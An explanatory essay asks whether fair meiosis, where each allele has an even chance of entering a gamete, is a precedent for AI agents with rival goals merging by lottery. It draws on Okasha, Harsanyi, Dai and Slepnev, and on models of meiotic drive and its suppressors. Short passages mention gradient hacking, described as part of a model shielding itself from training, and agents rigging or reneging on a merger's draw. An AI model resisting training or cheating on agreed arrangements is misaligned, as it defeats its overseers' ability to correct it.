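# Is fair meiosis a precedent for AI agents that merge by lottery?

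## Fair meiosis and merger by lottery

Sexual organisms usually pass on their genes by fair meiosis, in which each of the two rival copies of a gene has an equal chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. Merger by lottery is a proposal for AI agents with conflicting goals to pool their resources rather than fight, and to let a random draw decide whose goals those resources will serve. Chance settles a conflict in both cases, which is why fair meiosis has been suggested as a possible precedent.

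### The even chance in meiosis

Humans, like most animals and plants, are diploid, meaning they carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and so two copies of nearly every gene. The copies can differ. Biologists call alternative versions of a gene alleles, and they call an organism with two different alleles of a gene a heterozygote. Meiosis is the cell division that produces gametes, the egg and sperm cells, which carry only one set of chromosomes. (Two gametes fuse at fertilization and restore the double set.) A heterozygote with the alleles A and a, written Aa, therefore can't put both into one gamete, and meiosis normally sends A to half of the gametes and a to the other half. Zanders (2022), in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?*, credits this rule to Gregor Mendel, who worked it out long before anyone had shown that chromosomes carry genes. Ågren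 and Clark (2018) note in *Selfish genetic elements* that biologists sometimes call meiosis "fair" because each allele has this 50 percent chance.

The even chance arises differently in the two sexes. In a male, one precursor cell produces four sperm, two with A and two with a, so chance enters only later, when one of many sperm reaches the egg. In a female, chance enters at the division itself, because only one product becomes an egg. The remaining chromosomes end up in small cells called polar bodies, which leave no descendants. Either way, each child of an Aa parent has a one-half probability of receiving A from that parent, independently of its siblings, so the chance that A reaches none of four children is one in sixteen.

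Suppose the same organism also has two alleles, B and b, of a second gene. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, they are unlinked. The allele a gamete receives for one gene then doesn't affect which allele it receives for the other, so AB, Ab, aB and ab gametes each make up about a quarter of the total. If A and B lie close together on one chromosome, with a and b on its partner, the genes are linked. Most gametes are then AB or ab, and the other two kinds arise only when the paired chromosomes swap segments at a point between the two genes. Linkage changes which alleles tend to be inherited together, but each allele still has a one-half chance of entering any given gamete.

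A driver is an allele that gets into more than half of a heterozygote's successful gametes, an effect called meiotic drive. Some drivers end up in the egg more often than in a polar body; others kill the sperm that lack them. Zanders describes a pair of linked genes in a nematode worm. One makes a toxin that the mother deposits in her eggs, and the other makes the antidote, so offspring without the pair die. Ågren and Clark reserve "meiotic drive" for distortion during meiosis proper, whereas Zanders counts drivers that act later, even after fertilization. The wider usage suits a comparison with AI, where the odds matter more than the stage at which they are skewed. Biologists describe drivers as cheating, though alleles have no intentions. Drive often reduces the organism's fertility, other genes often evolve to suppress it, and most genes do follow Mendel's law.

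### Why AI agents might merge

In the essay *The Hour I First Believed*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines two superintelligent AIs that meet between our galaxy and Andromeda. One was built by humans and wants to convert the universe into paperclips. The other was built by aliens and wants thumbtacks. They could fight, but either might lose everything. The winner would have used resources for weapons that it could have made into paperclips or thumbtacks, and it might be left too weak to hold off a third party. The loser might also destroy what they were fighting over. And if both can predict how the war would go, they have little reason to fight it.

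A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander thinks that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better by merging. If both agree that the paperclip maker would win a war with probability 60 percent, they can rewrite themselves into a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor can use each resource for whatever it is best at producing, without trade, and it presents a united front to outsiders. Writers on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, call such a deal a values handshake. The odds of winning a war matter because they determine each side's fallback, which is what it gets without a deal. An agent that expects more from its fallback than from the merger will stay out.

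The idea is older than Alexander's essay. In *trade or merge?*, posted to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on a lasting one, because managers and staff have their own goals. Dai suggested that AIs might avoid this last cost. Two AIs could build a third, check during construction that it has the agreed goals, and hand over everything they own. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. A later LessWrong post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues further that AIs that can combine their goals would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

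Dai suggested giving the third AI a weighted average of the original agents' goals. A utility function represents an agent's preferences as numbers, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the original agents have utility functions U₁ and U₂, a weighted-sum merger gives the successor wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where the weight w is between 0 and 1 and reflects how the bargaining went.

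The formula is supported by a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if the original agents and their successor all maximize expected utility, and the successor respects every preference that all the originals share, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that an AI that combines people's preferences in any other way can make a choice that is bad for every one of them. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want after reflection.)

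### Where a weighted sum leaves the conflict open

Let the two agents divide a dollar. The paperclip maker gets a share x, the thumbtack maker gets 1 − x, and each values money linearly, so that the last cent is worth as much to it as the first. A weighted-sum successor then maximizes

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

If w is greater than one half, the best x is 1 and the paperclip maker's side gets the whole dollar; if w is smaller, the thumbtack side gets it. At exactly one half, the term in x disappears and the sum is one half however the successor splits the money, so it is indifferent. No weight makes it prefer an even split or any other division of the dollar between the two sides. Even when it is indifferent, a slight difference in what the dollar can buy for each side would lead it to give the whole dollar to the side that can buy more.

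The same arithmetic is a problem for Alexander's 60-40 mix. A successor that maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks would make thumbtacks only from material that yielded more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. If all material served both purposes equally well, it would make no thumbtacks. The thumbtack maker would then do better to fight, since it had a 40 percent chance of winning a war.

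The sum can't settle the choice, but a random draw can. In a merger by lottery, the agents agree on the odds, hold the draw, and build a successor that serves whichever goals the draw picked. If the paperclip maker wins with probability p, the expected shares of the dollar are p and 1 − p, so the agents can reach any division of expected value by setting p. The successor is an ordinary maximizer because the draw happens before it is built.

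Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, wrote the LessWrong comments that make this argument. In the discussion beneath *Complete Class*, a post on the foundations of decision theory by abramdemski (2018), he explained how merging AIs could reach any point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Maximizing a weighted sum reaches the frontier's corners. Adding a tie-break ("maximize the sum, and among equals favour the first agent") reaches some points at the ends of flat stretches. Choosing randomly among such functions reaches the rest. For the dollar, the frontier is a single flat stretch, from everything for one side to everything for the other, so almost all of it can be reached only by the random choice.

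Another commenter, jessicata, doubted that the tie-break was needed, since any point on a flat face is already a mixture of its corners. Slepnev was thinking of frontiers that pass smoothly from flat to curved, and granted that the problem does not arise if things are finite enough. The two agreed on the main point, that mixtures of weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal result.

Jessicata's caution in the same discussion matters more than the tie-break. She pointed out that a result may maximize some weighted sum even if nobody reached it by maximizing one. Her example was Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. In the dollar game, with a fallback of nothing, that product is x(1 − x), which peaks at fifty cents each. *Total utilitarianism is fine* generalizes this to a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies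 utilities instead of adding them and can select any point on a flat frontier. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives the paperclip maker sixty cents and the thumbtack maker forty, which is Alexander's mix without a coin toss.

The dollar game shows that a weighted sum is not enough, but it does not show that a lottery is the only remedy. An agent with linear values does not care whether it gets fifty cents for certain or an even chance of a dollar. Whether a lottery is better than a split depends on how the agents value partial success.

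| Value to each agent of a share x | Even split gives each | Fair coin toss gives each (expected) | What a successor with equal weights does |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (each extra bit matters less) | 0.71 | 0.50 | splits evenly |
| x (each bit matters equally) | 0.50 | 0.50 | is indifferent among all splits |
| x² (each extra bit matters more) | 0.25 | 0.50 | gives everything to one side, no matter which |
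| 1 if x is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | satisfies one side, no matter which |

The bottom row is Dai's example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), written some weeks after the first message. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each counts the future a success only if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe goes to its product. They can't both succeed, but both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or took half each. A weighted-sum successor would pursue whichever goal had even slightly better prospects. Suppose that paperclips would succeed with probability 0.80 and staples with probability 0.78, and that each AI would have a 0.30 chance in a war. A successor with equal weights would always pursue paperclips, leaving the staple maker with nothing, so the staple maker would refuse to merge. A fair coin toss before construction to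 choose the successor's goal would give the two AIs chances of 0.40 and 0.39, both better than their chances in a war.

Dai concluded from the case that two rational AIs might agree only to an "irrational" merger. In standard decision theory, a mixture of two outcomes is never worth more than the better of the two, so an agent that strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain result violates the theory. Slepnev's procedure partly avoids this problem, because whichever successor the agents build obeys the standard theory. The preference for a toss belongs instead to the pair of agents before the merger, and decision theorists disagree about whether a pair can have preferences.

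AI agents might seldom need the lottery. In a later comment on merging AIs, Slepnev, again as cousin_it, expected agents with realistic, complicated preferences to face a curved frontier, where a deterministic merger is best, and to need coin tosses only where the frontier is flat. On that view, merger by lottery is for conflicts over something the parties cannot usefully share.

### The question and where the answers part

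Meiosis deals with that kind of conflict. A gamete carries only one allele of each gene, so it must get either A or a, not a mixture of the two. If the alleles stand for the agents and the gamete for the successor, fair meiosis looks like a merger by lottery in which each agent has an even chance. The question is whether it is also a precedent, meaning that its long success should make us more confident that AI agents would adopt such a lottery and abide by the result.

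On one view, fair meiosis is a precedent for AI agents that merge by lottery. Rival alleles have conflicting interests in a loose but useful sense, a draw with equal odds settles the conflict, and complex bodies depend on the result. Biologists already compare the arrangement to human institutions. Zanders, for example, likens the genes that keep meiotic drivers in check to the police.

Sceptics regard the likeness as superficial. Richard Dawkins, in a passage that Ågren and Clark quote, allows biologists to talk as if genes had conscious aims so long as they can translate the "sloppy language back into respectable terms". In those terms, alleles don't agree to anything, and fair meiosis may have only the word "lottery" in common with a merger of AI agents.

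One could also hold that designed agents need no precedent. Dai and Slepnev argue from expected utility and bargaining, without appealing to biology, and their arithmetic would hold even if meiosis had never evolved. On this view, whether the lottery resembles fair meiosis has no bearing on its merits.

Much of the disagreement is about how each arrangement arose and what its parties can foresee. Natural selection produced fair meiosis, whereas AI agents would have to agree to their lottery. Unlike an allele, an agent can work out before the draw what it stands to lose, and decide afterwards whether to honour the result. The number of draws also differs, since an allele that misses one gamete may get into the next, while a merger may happen only once and be permanent. The success of alleles A and a can be compared by counting the copies passed on, but no similar scale ranks paperclips against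 thumbtacks. Finally, two AIs that have yet to merge do not share a body, as rival alleles do. Those alleles depend on the body's fertility, so a driver that damages it harms its own prospects as well as those of the other alleles.

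## The case that fair meiosis is a precedent

The argument for a precedent starts from the way fair meiosis aligns the interests of rival alleles. As long as an allele's chance of entering a gamete stays at one half, it can leave more copies only if the organism leaves more gametes, which helps its rival just as much. The biologist Egbert Leigh emphasized this in 1971, and biologists now accept it as a principle. If the draw alone aligns the alleles' interests, a draw between AI agents should align theirs too.

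Okasha (2012), *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, gives the most exact version of the biological half of the argument. It compares fair meiosis with a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi also has a theorem on combining preferences, which supports weighted-sum mergers, but the thought experiment is a separate argument.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

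Harsanyi asked how a society should choose between arrangements that suit different people, such as two ways of distributing the same resources. In papers from 1953 and 1955, he imagined an observer who must choose without knowing which member of the society they will become. The philosopher John Rawls later made this condition famous as the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of becoming each person and maximizes expected utility. When the observer imagines being a particular person, they take on that person's preferences.

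Suppose the society has two members, Ann and Ben. One arrangement gives Ann a utility of 8 and Ben a utility of 2, and another gives them 4 each. The observer values the first at ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 and the second at 4, and so chooses the first. The observer ranks arrangements by the members' average utility, which is how Harsanyi arrived at utilitarianism. Rawls thought that a rational person behind the veil would instead choose whatever was best for the worst-off member, which here is the second arrangement, because nobody gets less than 4.

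Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether Harsanyi's reasoning supports utilitarianism for people. Okasha argues that the assumptions critics dispute are sound in the genetic case, where "utility" is the number of gene copies.

### Okasha's Proposition 1

In Okasha's version, the society is a heterozygous organism, and its members are the alleles A and a. Each possible arrangement is a list of the successful gametes the organism might leave. In the list AAa, for example, the first two gametes carry A and the third carries a. That list is worth 2 to A, 1 to a, and 3 to the organism.

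When Okasha says that an allele prefers one list to another, he means that if the allele could influence which list came about, natural selection would lead it to bring about the preferred one. In this sense, A prefers Aa to aaa because it gets one copy rather than none, even though the organism leaves two gametes instead of three. Alleles of unlinked genes share the organism's preference for more gametes, because they do equally well whether a gamete carries A or a.

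Proposition 1 concerns two ways of putting a value on a list. The first is Harsanyi's. Take the list AAa as settled, and let an observer have an even chance of being either allele. The observer's expected number of copies is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. For a list of N gametes of which k carry A, the sum is

½k + ½(N − k) = N/2.

The k cancels, so the observer cares how many gametes there are and not which allele they carry.

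The second way is to ask what the list is worth to A itself while meiosis is fair. A's identity is now settled and the list is uncertain. All that A can count on is that there will be three gametes, each with an even chance of carrying it. There are eight equally likely lists of three gametes: one contains no copies of A, three contain one, three contain two, and one contains three. The average is

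(1 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3)/8 = 1.5.

For N gametes it is N/2, and it is also N/2 for a. By Proposition 1, the two methods always rank the lists identically. Since N/2 rises with N, this is also the organism's ranking.

The algebra is simple, and Okasha emphasizes that it describes a real situation. Alleles do face an even draw, whereas Harsanyi's observer, who chooses a society without knowing their place in it, is imaginary. A would still gain just as much from getting into every gamete, but the draw removes the unequal outcomes from the options that A could help to bring about, and the two alleles agree about all the options that remain.

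The proposition also explains why Okasha preferred Harsanyi to Rawls. A Rawlsian chooser would rank Aa above aaa, because Aa gives the worse-off allele one copy and aaa gives it none. But under fair meiosis, each allele's expected number of copies is 1.5 with three gametes and only 1 with two, so selection favours producing three.

A merger has only one draw, whereas meiosis has one for every gamete. This is not a problem for Proposition 1. Okasha points out that an organism could in principle toss a single coin and put the winning allele into all its gametes. With two gametes, each allele would then have an even chance of two copies or none, so its expected number of copies would still be one.

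### What cheating would pay

A fair draw is valuable because, without one, an allele can gain copies even while harming the organism that carries it. Suppose an Aa organism leaves two successful gametes, so that under a fair draw the expected number of copies of each allele is one. Now suppose A becomes a driver that gets into three quarters of the successful gametes but damages the organism, reducing its output by a quarter, to an average of 1.5. A's expected number of copies rises to ¾ × 1.5 = 1.125, while a's falls to 0.375.

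| | Gametes | Copies of A | Copies of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair odds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A takes three quarters and harms the organism | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Fair odds, A harms the organism | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fair odds, A helps the organism | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a three-quarters share, A gains as long as the organism keeps more than two thirds of its output. If A got into every gamete, it would gain even if it destroyed almost half of the output. Selection can therefore spread an allele that harms every organism that carries it, and Okasha works through a case of this kind.

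Once the odds are fixed at one half, A loses a quarter of a copy from the same harm. A gains only from changes that raise the organism's output, like the one in the last row, and these benefit allele a equally. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, a paper on how groups become individuals, says that fair meiosis places the alleles "in the same boat" until they separate.

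### Ridley's version

Others had connected meiosis with the veil of ignorance before Okasha. The biologists David Haig and Carl Bergstrom noted the similarity in passing in 1995, and Steven Frank did so in 2003. Mark Ridley discussed it at length in the popular science book *Mendel's Demon* (2000), using Rawls's version of the veil rather than Harsanyi's.

Ridley also located the veil in crossing over, a different part of meiosis in which paired chromosomes swap segments. Crossing over separates linked genes, so an allele may enter a gamete without its former neighbours. Most known drivers depend on a neighbouring gene, as a toxin gene depends on its antidote. If crossing over separates the two, the toxin gene can end up in a gamete that its own product destroys. Ridley's veil is therefore uncertainty about which alleles will end up together, and it prevents what biologists call selfish cabals.

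Okasha accepts the biology but thinks Ridley compared the wrong feature of meiosis to the uncertainty of Harsanyi's observer. The observer does not know which member of society they will be, and doubt about what the other members will be like has no bearing on their choice. This uncertainty corresponds to an allele's even chance of entering a gamete, not to the shuffling of the other alleles that accompany it, which crossing over produces. Okasha traces the mistake to confusing how meiosis is kept fair with what fairness achieves. Crossing over helps keep meiosis fair, while the even chance explains how fairness gives the alleles a common interest in the organism.

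Okasha concedes that crossing over also works against an allele that kills the sister of the gamete it occupies, since after the swap that sister may contain a copy of the same allele. In that case, the uncertainty does concern the allele's own place. Okasha also endorses Ridley's conclusion that the veil works better for genes than for people, provided the veil is Harsanyi's rather than Rawls's.

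In the AI case, the draw over the successor's goals corresponds to an allele's even chance of entering a gamete, and whatever prevents an agent from rigging that draw corresponds to crossing over. This safeguard could work very differently from crossing over without weakening the claim that a fair draw aligns the parties.

### Whether the origin of the draw matters

An obvious objection to the precedent is that genes never bargained over meiosis, but advocates can reply that the alignment does not depend on bargaining. Proposition 1 does not refer to how the odds came to be even, and Okasha writes that the consequences of fairness follow "however this fairness is achieved". Okasha was comparing biological mechanisms, so applying the point to a draw that the parties agree on extends it. But in both cases, if neither party can change its share, each gains only when the total grows.

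Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, supports the extension with a model that he wrote to apply in economics as well as biology. A group depends on a shared resource, such as a forest that supplies food. One member's success is

W = (I/G) × (1 − G),

where I is how hard that member competes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G is the group's average. The first factor is the member's share, which rises with its own competitiveness. The second is the value of the resource, which falls as the group competes harder. If one member's behaviour is uncorrelated with the group's, the model settles where everyone competes at full strength and the resource is worth nothing.

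A draw with fixed odds replaces I/G with a constant. Success then depends only on the value of the resource, and competing harder can only reduce that value. Frank treats fair meiosis as one of several arrangements that remove the benefit of competing with neighbours. Dominant male pigtailed macaques, for example, break up fights between other members of their colony. When researchers put these males behind a wall, aggression rose, and the remaining monkeys groomed and played less. Similarly, ants that farm fungus keep rival strains out of their gardens, so the crop does not waste energy on competition.

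Frank addresses the related question of how cooperation starts among potential partners. Cooperators have to meet each other more often than they would by chance, but Frank says directly that the cause does not matter. They may recognize each other or happen to live nearby.

The veil of ignorance has also evolved without a lottery. Banded mongooses breed at the same time, and the adults do not know which pups are their own. In the experiment described in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, the adults' distribution of care reduced inequality among the pups. According to *Ignorance breeds fairness*, an article about the same research, pups that started out smaller caught up in size by three months and survived just as well to age one. *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013) adds further cases, such as group living and warning coloration,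 in which an individual's ignorance of its role or payoff can favour cooperation.

All these arrangements evolved, so they show that different biological causes can produce similar alignment. They provide weaker evidence about arrangements that people or machines design. But *Ignorance breeds fairness* says that human societies build veils of ignorance on purpose, to make decision makers work for the common good.

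In *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering*, the biologists Ågren, Haig and McCoy (2022) try to apply the principle of meiosis to the drawing of voting districts. To prevent districts from being drawn to favour a party or politician, they propose that an algorithm redraw them at random before every election. In Texas, it would scatter 36 points across the state, one for each seat in the US House of Representatives, placing them closer together where more people live, and then draw a district of equal population around each point. Because politicians could not foresee who their next voters would be, they would have reason to support measures that were popular beyond their present district.

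The proposal treats fair meiosis as a model for deliberate design, which is what the AI argument needs. It is still only a proposal, and Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that constant reshuffling could confuse voters and cut the ties between representatives and the places they serve. They also drew on crossing over. Random redistricting changes whose support a politician will need, much as crossing over changes which other alleles share an allele's chromosome, so it is closer to Ridley's veil than to Okasha's. A merger by lottery would apply the other half of meiosis, the draw that decides which rival goes forward.

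### From alleles to AI agents

No source found so far explicitly compares fair meiosis to a merger of AI agents. The argument combines two literatures that developed separately, one about genes and the other about agents that pool their resources. A few writers have come close to connecting them.

Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, compares meiotic drive with gradient hacking, a mostly hypothetical problem in which part of an AI model protects itself from training or steers it. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, describes meiosis as a form of government among genes and calls recombination, the reshuffling of linked genes, "the major genetic alignment technology". Elmore compares genes to the parts of a single model, and finds no direct counterpart to recombination in how developers train such models.

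In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that AIs might merge and act on a joint utility function instead of trading. He compares the possible result to the evolution of multicellular animals from single cells, and asks whether a Rawlsian veil of ignorance or a weighted combination of utility functions could settle what the merged mind would value. He does not discuss meiosis in the talk.

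The third is a biologist's account of how humans and AI systems might become parts of one evolving individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that this would require the human and the AI to reproduce as a unit. If AI systems formed lineages of their own, they might need policing or sanctions to stay aligned with their human partners. Rainey discusses partnership between humans and AI, not a merger between AIs with rival goals.

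The missing argument is easy to construct. Suppose the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker agree to build a successor that will control 10 units of resources, and to toss a fair coin to decide whose goals it will have. If each values resources linearly and gets nothing when it loses, each expects 5. If they could raise the successor's resources to 12, perhaps by sharing technical knowledge or scrapping weapons they no longer need, each would expect 6. Both therefore have reason to help raise them, even though the successor will serve only one maker's goals.

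Tampering with the draw has the same structure as meiotic drive. If the paperclip maker could use 2 of the 10 units to raise its odds from 50 to 70 percent, it would expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units instead of 5, while the thumbtack maker would expect 2.4. The paperclip maker would gain 0.6, but the pair would lose 2. If nothing can alter the odds, using those 2 units would reduce each agent's expected share by 1, so neither has a reason to do it.

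Fixed odds are enough to align the parties, even if they are unequal, although matching Harsanyi's observer requires equal odds. With a 60-40 draw, the increase from 10 to 12 is worth 1.2 to one agent and 0.8 to the other, so both still want it. Likewise, if allele A had a fixed three-quarters share, both A and a would still do best when the organism left the most gametes. This strengthens the case for a precedent, because AI agents of unequal strength would probably not accept equal odds.

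A lottery also gives the weaker side a stake in the successor's resources, which a weighted-sum merger may not. In Dai's example, the staple maker gets nothing from an equal-weight successor whether the successor controls 10 units or 12, so it has no reason to help enrich the successor, but it would have one if a coin toss decided the successor's goal. An enforceable split of the resources would align the two agents just as well, since half of 12 is also more than half of 10. The lottery is better when a split would be worthless to both, as when each needs 60 percent of the universe.

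The argument requires that the loser not mind how much the winner has. An allele left out of a gamete has no copy in it, however well that gamete does. A thumbtack maker that cares only about thumbtacks is in a similar position. But suppose it also hated paperclips, so that a successor with R units was worth R to it if it won the toss and −R if it lost. With a fair coin, the successor's expected value to it would be zero for any R, so it would have no reason to make the successor richer. Agents with directly opposed goals would need some other reason to cooperate.

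Biology supports this arithmetic with evidence that the incentive works in practice among parties that would each gain by cheating. *Mendel's First Law*, a modelling study of genes that suppress drivers, notes that fair meiosis holds at most places in the genome in most sexual species studied. Drivers that could spread while harming the organism have not overturned it. Frank observes that the resulting unity is so nearly complete that people speak of a genome as one thing and forget that its genes have separate interests.

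That record is strong evidence that rivals can build something complex together under a lottery that none of them controls, but weaker evidence that rivals without such a lottery would adopt one. The two alleles in an Aa organism face even odds from the start, even if one of them would do better under other terms, whereas a paperclip maker can refuse the lottery if it prefers its fallback.

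## Fairness by selection and fairness by agreement

The most general objection to the precedent is that alleles can't accept or refuse a lottery, as an AI agent such as a paperclip maker can. Alleles only behave as if they had interests. If fair meiosis arose without any party weighing its terms, we may learn little from its success about the terms that parties would accept.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made this worry precise in a 1998 chapter, *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*. Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which one a rational agent would choose if it wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Sober called this shortcut the heuristic of personification and argued that it can fail when the trait is cooperation.

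Suppose that helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and its partner with 3 more. A deliberator who takes the partner's behaviour as given will refuse to help, because it will have 1 more offspring by refusing, whatever the partner does. Selection, however, favours the behaviour that yields more offspring on average across a population. If helpers meet other helpers 80 percent of the time, and refusers meet helpers only 20 percent of the time, helpers average 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 extra offspring and refusers average 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so helping spreads.

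Sober's conclusion assumes that the deliberator follows the dominance principle, which forbids any option that does worse than another whatever happens. Some decision theorists would have the agent treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. The agent would then help, and the contrast with selection would disappear. The example is still a reason for caution in arguing from alleles to agents, because an arrangement can succeed under selection because of factors that would not persuade a bargainer, such as who tends to meet whom.

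### Interests without consent

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, objects to personifying genes. In a 2009 passage that Veit (2021) quotes in *Agential thinking*, he calls the picture of evolution as a contest between entities with agendas "something of a trap". He grants that thinking this way helps in some contexts, but thinks it misleads people about foundations and is hard for them to stop.

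He defended the warning in a published exchange with reviewers of his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011). His example came from the biologists Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In it, simple asexual organisms can make a useful chemical in either of two ways, each due to a different allele. Making the chemical lowers the producer's own fitness, and the benefit goes to its neighbours. An organism with both alleles dies. If the two kinds of producer live beside each other, while non-producers live among themselves, both producer alleles spread, though neither ever helps a copy of itself.

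Someone looking for a selfish gene behind this generosity would find none and wrongly expect the generosity to die out. Godfrey-Smith argues that calling the two alleles partners adds nothing true to the observation that they occur together and benefit each other. A sceptic about the precedent can say the same about applying the word "agreement" to meiosis.

The evolutionary biologist David Haig has defended strategic talk about genes as "a way for us to be smart when we think about evolutionary problems". In *The Strategic Gene*, Haig (2012) defines his terms without assuming that genes have minds. A gene is whatever makes the difference between two alternatives, its phenotype is the effect of that difference, and the environment is everything the alternatives share. When Haig writes of choosing, he describes environments as choosing among genes, which make no choices themselves.

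David Queller, one of Godfrey-Smith's reviewers, illustrates the shortcut with an allele that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. A full sibling shares the allele by descent with probability ½ and a half-sibling with probability ¼. The allele therefore gains ½ and loses ¾, so selection would not favour it. A full population model would take much longer to give the same answer. Another reviewer, Daniel Dennett, complained that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no examples of biologists misled by the shortcut. Godfrey-Smith conceded that no argument from principle can refute a rule of thumb that gives good results.

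On meiosis, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that an organism that can behave in several ways faces something like a choice, whereas nothing a gene does is "literally choice-like". One allele displaces another in a population over many generations, and biologists find this easier to picture as a gene trying out alleles and keeping the best. Haig's defence therefore justifies talk of what an allele stands to gain, but not talk of consent. Okasha needed only the former to show that a fair draw aligns rival alleles. Neither allele would have had a reason to consent anyway, since, as Okasha says, allele A would do better if four fifths of the gametes carried it, and allele a would do better with the opposite bias.

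### A driver that leaves every organism worse off

Okasha's example of a driver shows what can happen when nothing enforces the even draw. At first every organism is aa and leaves 10 successful gametes. A mutation then produces A, which drives and harms the organism. An Aa organism leaves 9 successful gametes, of which 6 carry A and 3 carry a. An AA organism leaves 8.

Let p be the frequency of A in the population and q the frequency of a, and suppose that the organisms mate at random. A copy of A has another A as its partner with probability p, and the two copies then share 8 gametes. With probability q its partner is a, and it gets 6. The same reasoning applies to a, so the average numbers of copies left are

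for each A: 4p + 6q

for each a: 3p + 5q.

The difference is p + q, which is always 1, so A leaves one more copy than a at every frequency and spreads until a disappears. When A is rare, its frequency grows by about a fifth each generation.

These outputs do not produce a stable balance, although a footnote in Okasha's paper gives one with A at a frequency of about 0.45. For the a allele to survive, AA organisms would have to leave fewer than 6 gametes. If they left 4, each A would average 2p + 6q, and the two alleles would balance at a frequency of one half. The mean output would then be ¼ × 4 + ½ × 9 + ¼ × 10 = 8.

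With the original numbers, output also falls from 10 to 8, since every organism ends up AA. Each A now leaves 4 copies, fewer than the 5 that each a left in the original population. Drive no longer benefits A, because an AA organism has no rival allele to take gametes from, but the harm remains. Two bargainers who foresaw this would have a reason to prevent it. Selection involves no foresight, and A outbreeds a at each step.

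### How suppressors restore the even draw

Most genes nevertheless follow Mendel's law. Biologists usually explain this by the effect of drivers on the organism's other genes. Egbert Leigh, who had pointed out in 1971 that fair meiosis aligns the interests of alleles, later compared the genome to a parliament whose members gain from stopping "cabals of a few". A gene on another chromosome gets into no extra gametes when A drives, but it loses copies when the organism leaves fewer gametes. Selection therefore tends to favour a variant of that gene that blocks the driver.

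Ilan Eshel gave the idea a mathematical form in 1985. He considered modifiers, genes that alter the odds at another gene. If a modifier is unlinked to the gene it affects, selection favours variants that bring the odds closer to one half and removes variants that move them further away. But a modifier close to A on the same chromosome tends to enter the same gametes as A, so it can spread by making A's drive stronger.

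*Mendel's First Law* (Carl Veller, 2022) uses a model to measure how strongly selection favours a suppressor. In the model, a driver, D, competes with an ordinary allele, d, and gets into a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of a Dd organism's gametes, where δ is the strength of drive. An organism with two copies of D loses a fraction s of its fitness, while organisms with one copy or none are equally fit. If δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, D enters 52.5 percent of a Dd organism's gametes and settles at a frequency of δ/s = 0.5. A suppressor then appears on another chromosome and restores even odds between D and d.

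The suppressor does nothing for the health of the organism it is in. It spreads because it ends up in slightly healthier offspring, and the size of the benefit depends on three quantities:

- Half of all organisms are Dd, and only in these can the suppressor change the odds.
- In a Dd organism, it reduces the chance that a gamete carrying it also carries D by δ/2, or 0.025.
- An offspring that inherits D from one parent has an even chance of inheriting another D from the other, which costs it 0.05 of its fitness on average.

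Their product is 0.000625. Part of the association between the suppressor and d persists into later generations, which roughly doubles the benefit. Writing p for the frequency of D, Veller's formula for the suppressor's advantage is

2p²(1 − p)δs = 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00125.

A new suppressor with an advantage of about an eighth of one percent usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. It survives with a probability of roughly twice its advantage, or about 1 in 400. If this is how meiosis stays fair, many suppressor mutations are lost for each one that lasts.

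### Bystanders and victims

A suppressor can also arise very close to the driver's place on the chromosome. If it arises beside D, it almost always dies out, because it is tied to a harmful allele whose drive it has just switched off. It does much better beside d. Before the suppressor appeared, d's carriers were healthier than average but d lost gametes to D, and the two effects cancelled out. With the suppressor, d stops losing gametes and its carriers are still healthier than average. This gives the suppressor an advantage of about p²s, or 0.025, which is 20 times that of a suppressor on another chromosome. About 1 in 20 of the suppressors that arise beside d survive, or 1 in 40 of all those that arise at this spot.

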